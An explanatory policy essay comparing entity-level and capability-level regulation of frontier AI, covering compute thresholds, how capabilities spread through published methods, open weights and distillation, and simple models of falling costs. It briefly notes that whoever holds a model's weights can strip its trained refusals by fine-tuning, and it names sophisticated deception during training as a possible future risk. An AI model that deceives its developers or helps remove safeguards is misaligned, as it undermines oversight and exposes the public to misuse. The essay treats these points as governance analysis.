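# Entity-Level and Capability-Level AI Governance: Regulating Developers and the Spread of Dangerous Capabilities

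## What it means to regulate a developer or a capability

Entity-level and capability-level regulation are two approaches to governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An entity-level rule applies to a company because of characteristics such as its revenue or research spending, and governs its conduct as a whole. A capability-level rule either applies because of what an AI system can do, whoever holds it, or controls how that ability spreads. Both approaches respond to the worry that the most capable models at a given time, known as the frontier, may give their users dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could help cause mass harm, for example through biological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

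*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten firms in the United States build frontier systems, and that such systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator cannot fully address dangerous capabilities by watching only these firms, because capabilities also spread from their first developer to others, including small companies, foreign companies and private individuals. This process is called diffusion.

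### Trigger and duties

A rule has two parts, which people debating AI law often conflate. The trigger is the condition that determines whether the rule applies. The duties are what the rule requires of those it applies to.

Most triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. For AI, the quantity has usually been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

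A law's trigger and the duties it imposes can be chosen separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a trigger such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, with duties that cover everything risky the company does, including matters not directly connected with any model, such as staff vetting. They also describe a hybrid in which training a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP would bring its developer under the same company-wide duties. The combinations below are illustrations and are not taken from any statute.

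| Trigger | With duties on the whole company | With duties on one model |
|---|---|---|
| The company spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Report regularly on dangerous capabilities found in any of its systems | Publish a current description of how each public model should behave |
| A model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train | Vet staff and guard research secrets throughout the company | Write a safety plan for that model |
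| A test shows that a model has a dangerous capability | Strengthen security throughout the company | Restrict access to that model |

The choice of trigger also limits how early a duty can begin. A company can estimate training compute before training starts, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, but it can get test results only once the model exists, and it learns the number of users only after release. A rule triggered by a test result therefore comes too late to govern the choice of that model's training data. Some quantities are also easier for outsiders to check than others. A data centre operator may be able to verify how much computation a customer used, while the size of the training data may be known only to the company.

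### Four kinds of rule

Bank supervision is the familiar analogue for an entity-level rule. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, gives minimum capital requirements as its leading example (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev 2022). Such a requirement ties a bank's own capital to the riskiness of its assets. It therefore constrains the combination of how the bank funds itself and how it lends, and a supervisor cannot calculate it from any single loan. The supervisor is concerned that the bank itself might fail.

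A model-based rule applies to a model because of a technical property, usually its training compute. It resembles drug approval, where the law examines each product. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that banks and medicines are regulated differently because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, whereas a manufacturer usually can't make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. Drug development also changes more slowly than AI development. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that thresholds designed before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed those models, which were plainly at the frontier.

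Use-based rules apply to what people do with an AI system. For example, a bill that Texas legislators considered in 2025 would have required risk-management plans from businesses that used AI in decisions about hiring, insurance or loans. A cap on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house works the same way if it applies to every lender, regardless of the lender's size or other business.

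The closest everyday analogy to capability-level rules is the American limit on lead in children's products. A laboratory tests the accessible parts of a toy, and the toy is illegal if they contain more than 100 parts per million of lead, whether a multinational or a one-room workshop made it.

Financial regulators have learned that regulating firms and regulating activities each leave a gap. The IMF's *Effective Shadow Banking Regulation Must Cover Activities and Entities* (2014) shows this with a grid of firms and activities. A rule that covers one type of firm misses an activity that moves to another type. A rule on the activity still applies after the move, but it misses firms that switch to a different activity with much the same economic result. In AI, a rule on large developers would miss a dangerous capability in a small developer's model, and a rule on a listed capability would miss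 an unlisted one that does similar harm. Borio and colleagues conclude that neither kind of rule is better in general and that the two can reinforce each other, so regulators usually have to decide how much to rely on each.

### Two senses of "capability-level"

People use "regulating a capability" for two policies that have little in common in practice. In the first, a test result triggers regulation. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a threshold on how well a model identifies software vulnerabilities, which could single out models useful for cyberattacks. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of expert workshops on how to define frontier AI, list test performance among the criteria that might supplement a compute threshold. This kind of policy needs a test that both regulators and developers trust.

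In the second sense, the law controls how a capability spreads. This approach is modeled on nuclear nonproliferation. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that people could misuse, and build in technical measures against misuse. None of these steps requires testing a particular model first. For example, an export control on chips applies before anyone has trained anything on them.

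Commentators dispute how far the nuclear comparison holds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chips are also physical, but a finished model is a computer file. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controls on what developers build and how it spreads become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that they hold back beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

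Toner and Fist observe that "frontier AI" can mean models at the current cutting edge, a group that changes every few months, or any model above a certain level of risk, a group that only grows. Toner makes the same distinction between "frontier targets" and "fixed-capability targets". Both senses differ from entity-level regulation in what they target. Suppose a new model is the first that can help a novice attack a power grid. A rule aimed at the moving frontier covers the model on release but stops covering it once better ones appear. The danger to the grid remains, and more people can now produce it because the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls steeply. A rule about help with attacks on power grids has to keep applying as more people gain that ability, whereas rules triggered by very high spending tend to follow the frontier.

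### How a model is made, served and altered

Knowing what a model consists of helps explain how a capability spreads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model in rough outline as a large network of simple processing nodes, with weights that are the numbers setting the strength of each connection between them. An algorithm sets these numbers during training, rather than a person writing them by hand. After the network processes an example and produces an output, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller.

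The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then train the base model further to prepare it for use. One method, fine-tuning, uses a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images for a medical model. Another, reinforcement learning, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reasoning models have learned through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

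Training produces a model's weights, which a company can keep on its own servers while customers use the model through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Customers never possess the model. The company can read their requests, close an account, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights.

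Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. When a company runs the model on its own machines, it can also use filters to screen inputs and outputs, and have staff or software monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Someone who obtains the weights faces only the trained refusals and can try to remove them by fine-tuning.

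### Three routes by which a capability spreads

Published methods pass on knowledge of how to build something. A research paper may describe a training technique, a network design or a way of preparing data, and any competent laboratory can try it. Sometimes a product prompts the copying. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. By July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, basically all the other frontier companies had replicated the approach, including Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A laboratory that copies a method still has to supply nearly everything else, including chips, data and people who can run a large training project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of these at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system built from scratch. The first developer cannot take back a method that others have learned, but it can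 decline to publish and can guard its unpublished methods against theft.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download, run and alter the finished model. They skip pre-training and need only the hardware to run the model and, to alter it, some data and skill. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so well-resourced actors account for most of the added risk of misuse. These requirements limit how many people can make the first alteration, but they do much less to limit its spread because, as the framework also notes, whoever strips the safeguards from a model can pass the altered copy on to many others.

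Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can delete the model, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private machines, and later corrections reach only users who install them. Users can also modify the model, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment has to consider what it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Weights could also spread through theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that current data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

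In distillation, one model (the student) is trained to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as an ordinary and economical way to transfer skills from a large model to a small one. It becomes adversarial when the teacher's owner has not allowed it. The teacher's weights never leave the server, so keeping them secret does not prevent adversarial distillation.

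Distillation requires access to the teacher, a student model that already has some ability, and computing power to train the student. Estimates of the computing power needed depend on how ambitious the distillation is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger system. The AI company Anthropic has argued that distillation at scale still takes substantial compute, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* uses this point to argue that export controls on chips can restrain distillation. These claims can both be true, since a small set of examples may be enough to improve an already strong student but far too little to build up a weak one. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot by itself advance the frontier.

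A company that detects unauthorised distillation can close the accounts involved, but a model already trained on the outputs keeps the capabilities it gained. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that Chinese developers "lock in gains" with each generation of American models they distil. The size of those gains is less clear, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict it.

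A rule on one developer can govern that developer's decisions on all three routes: what it publishes, whether it releases its weights, how well it secures them, and how closely it watches for accounts that harvest its model's answers. It does not cover a university group that publishes a similar method, a rival outside the rule that releases the weights of an equally capable model, or a third party who fine-tunes a model already posted online. With distillation, the rule may cover the teacher model's owner but not the student model's owner. How much such a rule can achieve therefore depends on which routes a dangerous capability takes and how often those routes involve conduct the rule governs.

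## The case for regulating large developers, and the objection that it covers too little

Ball and Ramakrishnan build the most detailed case for entity-level rules on frontier AI, starting from the faults of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. A late amendment also required that the training compute cost at least $100 million for a model to be covered. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. Most supporters defended that figure as a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4.

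### Small models and the compute trigger

In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1 and a far smaller version, o1-mini. The small model outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and in coding, a skill relevant to cyberattacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They infer this from research by Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, which put the model at about 100 billion parameters (roughly, the number of its weights), but they caution that this figure could be wrong. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding.

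The example shows that a rule covering only models above a compute threshold will miss capable small ones. It is a weaker objection to using compute to decide which companies to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which training one model above the threshold imposes company-wide duties, and they think it could be a sensible intermediate step. This hybrid would have covered o1-mini if OpenAI had trained any model above the threshold. It would miss a small company whose only model is small but capable, as would a trigger based on very high spending.

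A second weakness of compute triggers is that capability increasingly depends on what happens after the main training run. A reasoning model does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on each question, and a training threshold does not count this inference compute, the computation spent on running a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a training threshold, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or spend more on inference than would normally be optimal. According to Caputo (2025), while capability grew mainly with the scale of pre-training, regulators could track the resources going into it, predict roughly what a new model would do, and concentrate on the few large companies involved. They stand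 to lose these advantages if that pattern ends. Caputo expects that more companies may then reach the frontier, which would be a problem for entity-level rules too.

Then there is the question of what to count. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99 percent of the total. By mid-2025 industry observers put later stages of training at 10 to 20 percent, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, who list the ambiguities that follow:

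- Developers use models to generate synthetic training data. Does that computation count?
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint. Does the repeated work count twice? Does an experimental technique count if it achieves nothing?
- If a model goes on learning after release, does all the computation used to run it become training compute?
- Suppose a regulated model helps to discover a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Does the law cover the new model?

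Each question has several defensible answers, and American states might choose different ones, so one state's law could cover a model that a similar law in another state exempts. Developers would favour whatever reading kept them below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training practices to stop them.

Agreed accounting rules could remove much of this ambiguity. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count data preparation and the teacher models used in distillation, exclude openly available resources, and accept reasonable estimates. It warns that if the rules also excluded recomputation and discarded branches of work, developers could hide substantial parts of what they did. Counting teacher models would bring some small models back above the threshold, since a distilled model's total would include part of the resources used to train its larger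 teacher. But accounting rules do not verify the figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported figures from developers, with no independent technical check.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper, and eventually burdens companies nowhere near the frontier. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, defend thresholds provided the law includes a way to update them. The Center for Data Innovation would instead define the frontier by comparison with the most advanced models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) does so by including any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A relative definition adjusts automatically as the best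 models improve but, like any rule aimed at the moving frontier, it stops covering models as they age, even if they are still dangerous.

Supporters of compute triggers mostly concede these faults but argue that the alternatives come too late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but warns that by the time anyone discovers a model's capabilities, a thief could already have stolen it. This is a good reason to keep compute as a first filter, the role that both Bommasani and colleagues and *Beyond Training* give it, but a weak reason to let compute determine which models a law covers.

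### Risks that no single model carries

The next argument is against model-based rules in general, so a better technical threshold would not answer it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe three scenarios that a rule about how developers handle their models would not cover. In the first, a developer guards a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. In the second, a developer fails to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its internal safety systems. In the third, a developer secretly abolishes a governance mechanism meant to guard against such failures.

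Internal use raises similar problems. A company might use a powerful model to trade on financial markets without ever releasing it, and the danger would depend partly on the company's staff, strategies and other systems. Two models can also be riskier together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that owns both a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has such data. Someone reviewing either model alone could miss what the two can do together.

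Models are also hard to regulate individually because developers keep changing them. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball writes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. A law that requires disclosure for each new model has to define "new", and a strict definition would require paperwork for every minor adjustment. Company-wide duties avoid this problem because a developer can report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or deploys, and separately on any major decision in between. These are strong reasons to give the duties a wide scope, but they do not show which trigger should bring a company under them.

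Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take the criticism of model-based rules further. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, a company that entity-level rules would cover. They use "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that do not come from advances in the underlying model, and they distinguish three that matter today:

- **Inference gain** comes from spending more computation on each task. In one experiment that they cite, a model with only 4 billion parameters performed on par with o3-mini at its high setting after researchers applied a new technique of this kind.
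- **Systems gain** comes from the software around a model, such as tools, instructions and arrangements of several cooperating agents. Google's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a software flaw unknown to the software's makers.
- **Asset gain** comes from resources that the developer never had, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

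All of these make it harder for a developer to establish before release what its model will enable. Goemans and colleagues see company-wide governance as one remedy, because a company can require a fresh review whenever it gives a model more time to reason or builds a new system around it. But their evidence also shows a limit of this remedy, since third parties built several of the systems for finding software flaws that they mention, and the method for building such a system spreads freely once somebody knows it. A rule on the original developer does not bind anyone else who builds the same system around open weights.

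Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the model still limits what a well-designed system can do, since most of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous outcomes, even if the best results still require a frontier model. Their reply strengthens the case against relying on tests of single models and against monitoring only the leading companies.

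### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative trigger that would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim that the models reason across many domains at a roughly human level. An insurer that builds a narrow system for processing claims would not be covered. Lawmakers could change the figure, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute test.

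Supporters of regulating large developers expect a trigger based on a company's spending to need fewer revisions than a technical one, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models do. Legislators without technical training can also follow those changes more easily. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets regulators focus their few experts on the largest developers.

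A company might respond by spreading its research across subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that existing law can deal with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a subsidiary and hold its owners responsible, bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related companies, and banking regulators look for common control. With so few companies at the frontier, a sudden division into small research firms would also be conspicuous. This answers the worry about splitting well enough, but disputes over what counts as research spending would remain, such as how to divide the cost of a data centre or an engineer's salary between research and serving customers. An advantage of using spending as the threshold is that accountants and auditors have long argued over such questions.

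Bommasani and colleagues place triggers of this sort in a wider scheme with four kinds of threshold.

| Kind of threshold | What it measures | Example from another field | Difficulty with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | The company, for example its number of employees | American workplace-safety rules exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from some injury records | Small companies can build influential models, and large ones in other industries may only be trying AI out |
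| Cost-level | The resources that go into a model, such as training compute | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Compute predicts risk poorly, and the figure needs frequent updating |
| Model-level | The model's properties, such as its results on a test of finding software flaws | The limit on lead in children's products | Regulators and developers have yet to agree which tests to trust |
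| Impact-level | The model's reach, such as its number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act gives extra scrutiny to platforms with 45 million monthly users | The figure exists only after release, and developers of open models may not know it |

They generally advise matching the threshold to the rule's purpose. A government that wants to protect start-ups can exempt small businesses, while one that wants to prevent misuse of a particular capability should base the threshold on tests of that capability. They caution against generic developer-level thresholds, and their main example is DeepSeek, which built highly influential models despite its small size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as headcount.

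This criticism applies only partly to the $1 billion trigger. Because the trigger counts spending on advanced AI research, it would include a laboratory with few staff and a vast computing budget but leave out a bank that is trying out a chatbot. However, a company may build a risky model for much less than $1 billion a year, and the trigger would miss it. Revenue would be a worse measure for this purpose, because a well-funded laboratory that sells almost nothing could train a frontier model and stay below any revenue threshold. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* recommends revenue as the measure to spare small developers the costs of compliance. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in that result.

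### Rewarding a developer for not looking

Ball and Ramakrishnan resist replacing proxies with a rule that covers any developer whose model turns out to have a dangerous capability, partly because the science is unsettled. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and these properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to establish. Ball and Ramakrishnan see helping society answer these questions as one of the main purposes of regulation at present, so they think it makes little sense for the law to wait for the answers.

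Their other reason is that such a law would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring legal duties that a developer could avoid by never looking. This would hurt the public, which depends on the large developers for much of what it knows about the risks of their models. In a footnote, though, Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that lawmakers might reasonably regulate developers whose systems clearly show certain highly dangerous capabilities, provided they draft the rule cautiously.

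How far the argument applies depends on who controls the testing. If an outside body runs the tests but the developer can refuse access, the developer has the same reason to refuse as it had to avoid testing the model itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models before release under this kind of arrangement, by agreement with developers and without a statutory mandate. Anyone with the hardware can test an open-weight model, and the developer cannot prevent it. Bommasani and colleagues see an advantage in test-based thresholds because outsiders may be able to reproduce the results. But outsiders can test open weights without permission only after the release, which is irreversible.

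Some proposals for capability-level rules make testing compulsory, which takes the choice away from developers and removes most of the incentive to avoid it. But the law then has to specify who must test before any results are known, so lawmakers would have to rely on something they can observe in advance, such as spending or compute. A workable system would therefore use a broad criterion that is easy to check to decide who must test, and the results to decide who bears heavier duties. Companies should not be left to decide whether they meet the first criterion. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies make that decision, and compliance was largely absent.

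Requiring developers to test their models leaves them some incentive not to find dangerous capabilities, because the result of a test depends on how hard the tester tries. Goemans and colleagues observe that a model's performance depends heavily on the software built around it, and that a developer may not find the best setup before release. A developer that will face new duties if a test finds a dangerous capability has a reason to stop searching early. Outside testers with full access and their own budget would not have that reason.

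Entity-level rules can also create the same incentive not to look for new capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers might have to disclose any major new capabilities they discover, but a developer that discovers none has none to disclose. Under their proposal, developers would also have to disclose which tests they ran, which would expose neglect without forbidding it. The incentive argument is therefore decisive only against a law whose coverage depends on what a developer chooses to find out. If a law requires outsiders to test, the remaining concern is how thorough the tests will be.

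### Dangerous capabilities behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise the most serious objection to their proposal. Rules for the largest developers might be inadequate if highly dangerous capabilities one day spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help many malicious people make biological weapons.

They reply first that such rules would still be necessary because the most advanced models would continue to pose risks of their own. Some would be new in kind, such as sophisticated deception during training, and others greater in degree, such as help with biological weapons from an agent of unprecedented ability. Somebody would still have to investigate those models. They make a persuasive case that entity-level rules would serve a purpose, but this doesn't answer the objection that the rules are insufficient.

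They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to the remaining risk. A second entity-level regime could work if only a manageable number of companies behind the frontier were building the dangerous systems, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. They think government restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without intensive cooperation between countries. Instead, they recommend massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient to attack, including with the help of frontier models, which are also likely to be the strongest defensive tools.

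Resilience has the great advantage that it works no matter how an attacker obtained a model. But it is an incomplete reply to this objection, because Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly describe a biological danger, and the remedy they name is protecting infrastructure. Stronger defences for a power grid do not protect people from a pathogen, which calls for different measures, such as screening laboratories' orders for synthetic DNA. Ball and Ramakrishnan also do not discuss how long the work would take compared with the time available.

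In his earlier paper on private governance, Ball argues that close attention to the frontier gives the state a "preview" of capabilities that many more people will soon have. He estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly 12 months, as algorithms improve by 400 percent a year and computing prices fall. The estimate is rough. If 400 percent means a fivefold gain, computing prices would also have to halve within the year to reach tenfold. At face value, it implies that a capability that costs $500 million to develop today would cost $50 million in a year and $5 million in two, far below a $1 billion trigger. An entity-level rule would give governments a year or two of warning, and its protective value would depend on what they did with that time.

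The same paper proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission licenses private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer accepts yearly audits and in return gains protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. If the commission finds that a private body has been negligent, it can withdraw the licence, and every developer certified by that body loses its protection. This discourages developers from choosing the most lenient body. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports the general approach but sees limits to it in securitised settings, where market incentives no longer drive development. The scheme is a weak answer to diffusion, since a developer with no fear of lawsuits has little reason to join. Ball calls it "unclear" how the problem of keeping safeguards on open-weight models will be resolved.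 In April 2025 he judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their marginal risk, and he left it to a future governance regime to decide whether that had changed.

There appear to be few published replies to the Carnegie paper. Goemans and colleagues come closest to one, and they reach much the same conclusion as the paper. They call entity governance "a foundational layer rather than a standalone solution" and say it works poorly for open-weight models, decentralised development and any setting where responsibility is fragmented. They add that licensing could favour established companies and that internal governance can become box-ticking.

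Ball and Ramakrishnan could have answered the objection better with one of their own examples. The theft of the training method is itself a case of diffusion, and only a rule on the company's conduct would have made the company guard the secret. Entity-level rules can therefore slow the spread of a capability at its source, but only until a company outside the rules develops it independently. Ball and Ramakrishnan place widespread dangerous capabilities in the future, but in June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were already citing DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) goes further, using a formal model to argue that the advantage of very large models will shrink over time until developers with little capital can offer much the same capabilities.

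## Models of how a dangerous capability becomes cheap and common

The prediction that small developers will catch up combines two claims. The first is that they will eventually be able to do what the leaders can do today, and the second is that the leaders will lose their advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model of what a developer gets for its money to show that the first claim can be true without the second.

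### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, money buys computation at a rate that depends on the price and speed of chips. Computation then produces performance at a rate that depends on the quality of the training algorithms. If a developer spends *i* on training compute, the performance *p* of its model is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, with two results. A given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. As an example of falling costs, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

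Suppose a model gains some dangerous capability, X, once its performance passes a certain level. A company with a very large budget is the first to train such a model. Later, a company with a moderate budget can train a model with X, and later still an individual can. Meanwhile, the first company's models have kept improving, and it may have discovered a second dangerous capability, Y.

This version of the model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that nobody can use a model that someone else trained. Dropping the first two assumptions widens the leaders' lead. Large companies have raised their spending faster than others (GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million), and they increasingly keep their best algorithms secret. Dropping the third can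 eliminate the lead, because once a developer releases a model's weights or someone steals them, other people can get that model's capabilities without waiting for training costs to fall.

The developers who spend the most will also not always be the first to encounter a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological tools like this could help someone develop a weapon without much computing power, but they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

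If so, entity-level rules are well suited to the period just after a capability appears, when only a few companies can have it and a rule can make them test for it, report it and protect the weights. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of large compute investors helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time". The access effect limits that time by adding developers the rule does not cover.

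A capability-level rule triggered by a test result still applies when the capability becomes cheap, but regulators have to enforce it against more developers each year, many of them small and hard to find. Controls on chips weaken for a similar reason. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Regulators would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

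Both causes of falling training costs weaken a fixed compute threshold. Cheaper chips push more models above it, while better algorithms allow models below it to have the dangerous capability. Use-based rules do not depend on training costs, but they deter only people who fear the penalty.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead

The leaders' advantage matters partly because they could use it for defence. A company with the best model might find and fix software flaws before anyone with a weaker model exploits them. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker protein model, for which a cure is hard to find even with a very capable one.

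The defence also fails if the advantage disappears, as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* predicts. The paper models two developers, one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year and one whose budget never changes. Both benefit from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year). The gap between their models' prediction errors widens at first, then closes because extra compute improves the leader's model less and less. With the paper's main parameters, the gap peaks a little over three years after the fixed budget was last enough to train a leading model. With an older estimate of how error falls with compute, it peaks after about ten years.

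*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, finds that whether the leader and the follower converge depends on the measure of performance. They always converge if the measure has an upper limit, such as a test score capped at 100 percent. If it has no limit, they converge only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. In the paper's example, a software engineer who wants an AI agent to complete tasks of a fixed length correctly will eventually notice little difference between cheap and expensive models, while one who wants the agent to take on ever longer tasks will go on preferring the expensive model.

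Many measures of safety can be expressed as either a success rate or a failure rate. A filter that stops 99.9 percent of attacks has a success rate only 0.9 percentage points higher than one that stops 99 percent, but it lets through a tenth as many attacks. A defender facing millions of attacks would care about how many get through, and by that measure a large developer could keep a useful lead indefinitely.

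Under either outcome, small developers eventually reach any fixed capability, because in both papers their effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows exponentially even though their budgets do not.

### How long a billion-dollar capability stays expensive

Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to develop today and that the cost falls by a constant factor *f* each year. After *t* years it costs $1 billion divided by f^t. Setting this equal to $10 million, a hundredth of the original cost, gives

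t = ln(100) / ln(f)

The table shows the result for several values of *f* and the times for two other budgets. The second row uses the product of the growth rates for chips and algorithms in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, and the last uses Ball's rough estimate of a tenfold fall in a year.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years to $100 million | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
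| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 3.9-fold | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The starting cost affects these times less than the rate of decline does. If the capability cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, a sixfold yearly fall would erase the difference in 1.3 years. Slowing the yearly fall from tenfold to threefold, however, more than doubles every time in the table. A rule that slows the spread of efficient training methods could therefore keep the capability expensive for longer than a rule that raises the cost of the first model.

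The calculation is crude. The cost of a particular capability may fall in jumps when someone finds a new method, or stop falling when suitable data runs out. A small developer also needs skilled people, whose pay does not fall with the price of chips. The calculation also leaves out developers who download open weights or distil an existing model instead of training their own.

### When binding the largest developers is enough

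As a capability becomes cheaper, more developers are in a position to release it, and one release may be enough to make it common. Suppose that ten developers have a dangerous capability and that each decides independently whether to release it openly. An entity-level rule covers five of them. Without the rule, each of these five would release it with probability 0.05. The other five are less cautious, and each releases it with probability 0.2. The chance of at least one release is one minus the chance that all ten hold back:

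1 − (0.95⁵ × 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.75

If none of the five covered developers ever releases the capability, the chance that at least one of the other five does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Perfect compliance lowers the risk by only about eight percentage points because the rule binds the developers who were already careful.

Different numbers give very different results.

| Situation | Chance of a release without the rule | Chance if the rule fully binds the covered five |
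|---|---|---|
| Five covered at 0.05 each, five uncovered at 0.2 each | 75% | 67% |
| Five covered at 0.05 each, one uncovered at 0.2 | 38% | 20% |
| Five covered at 0.2 each, five uncovered at 0.05 each | 75% | 23% |
| Five covered at 0.2 each, no uncovered developer has the capability | 67% | 0% |
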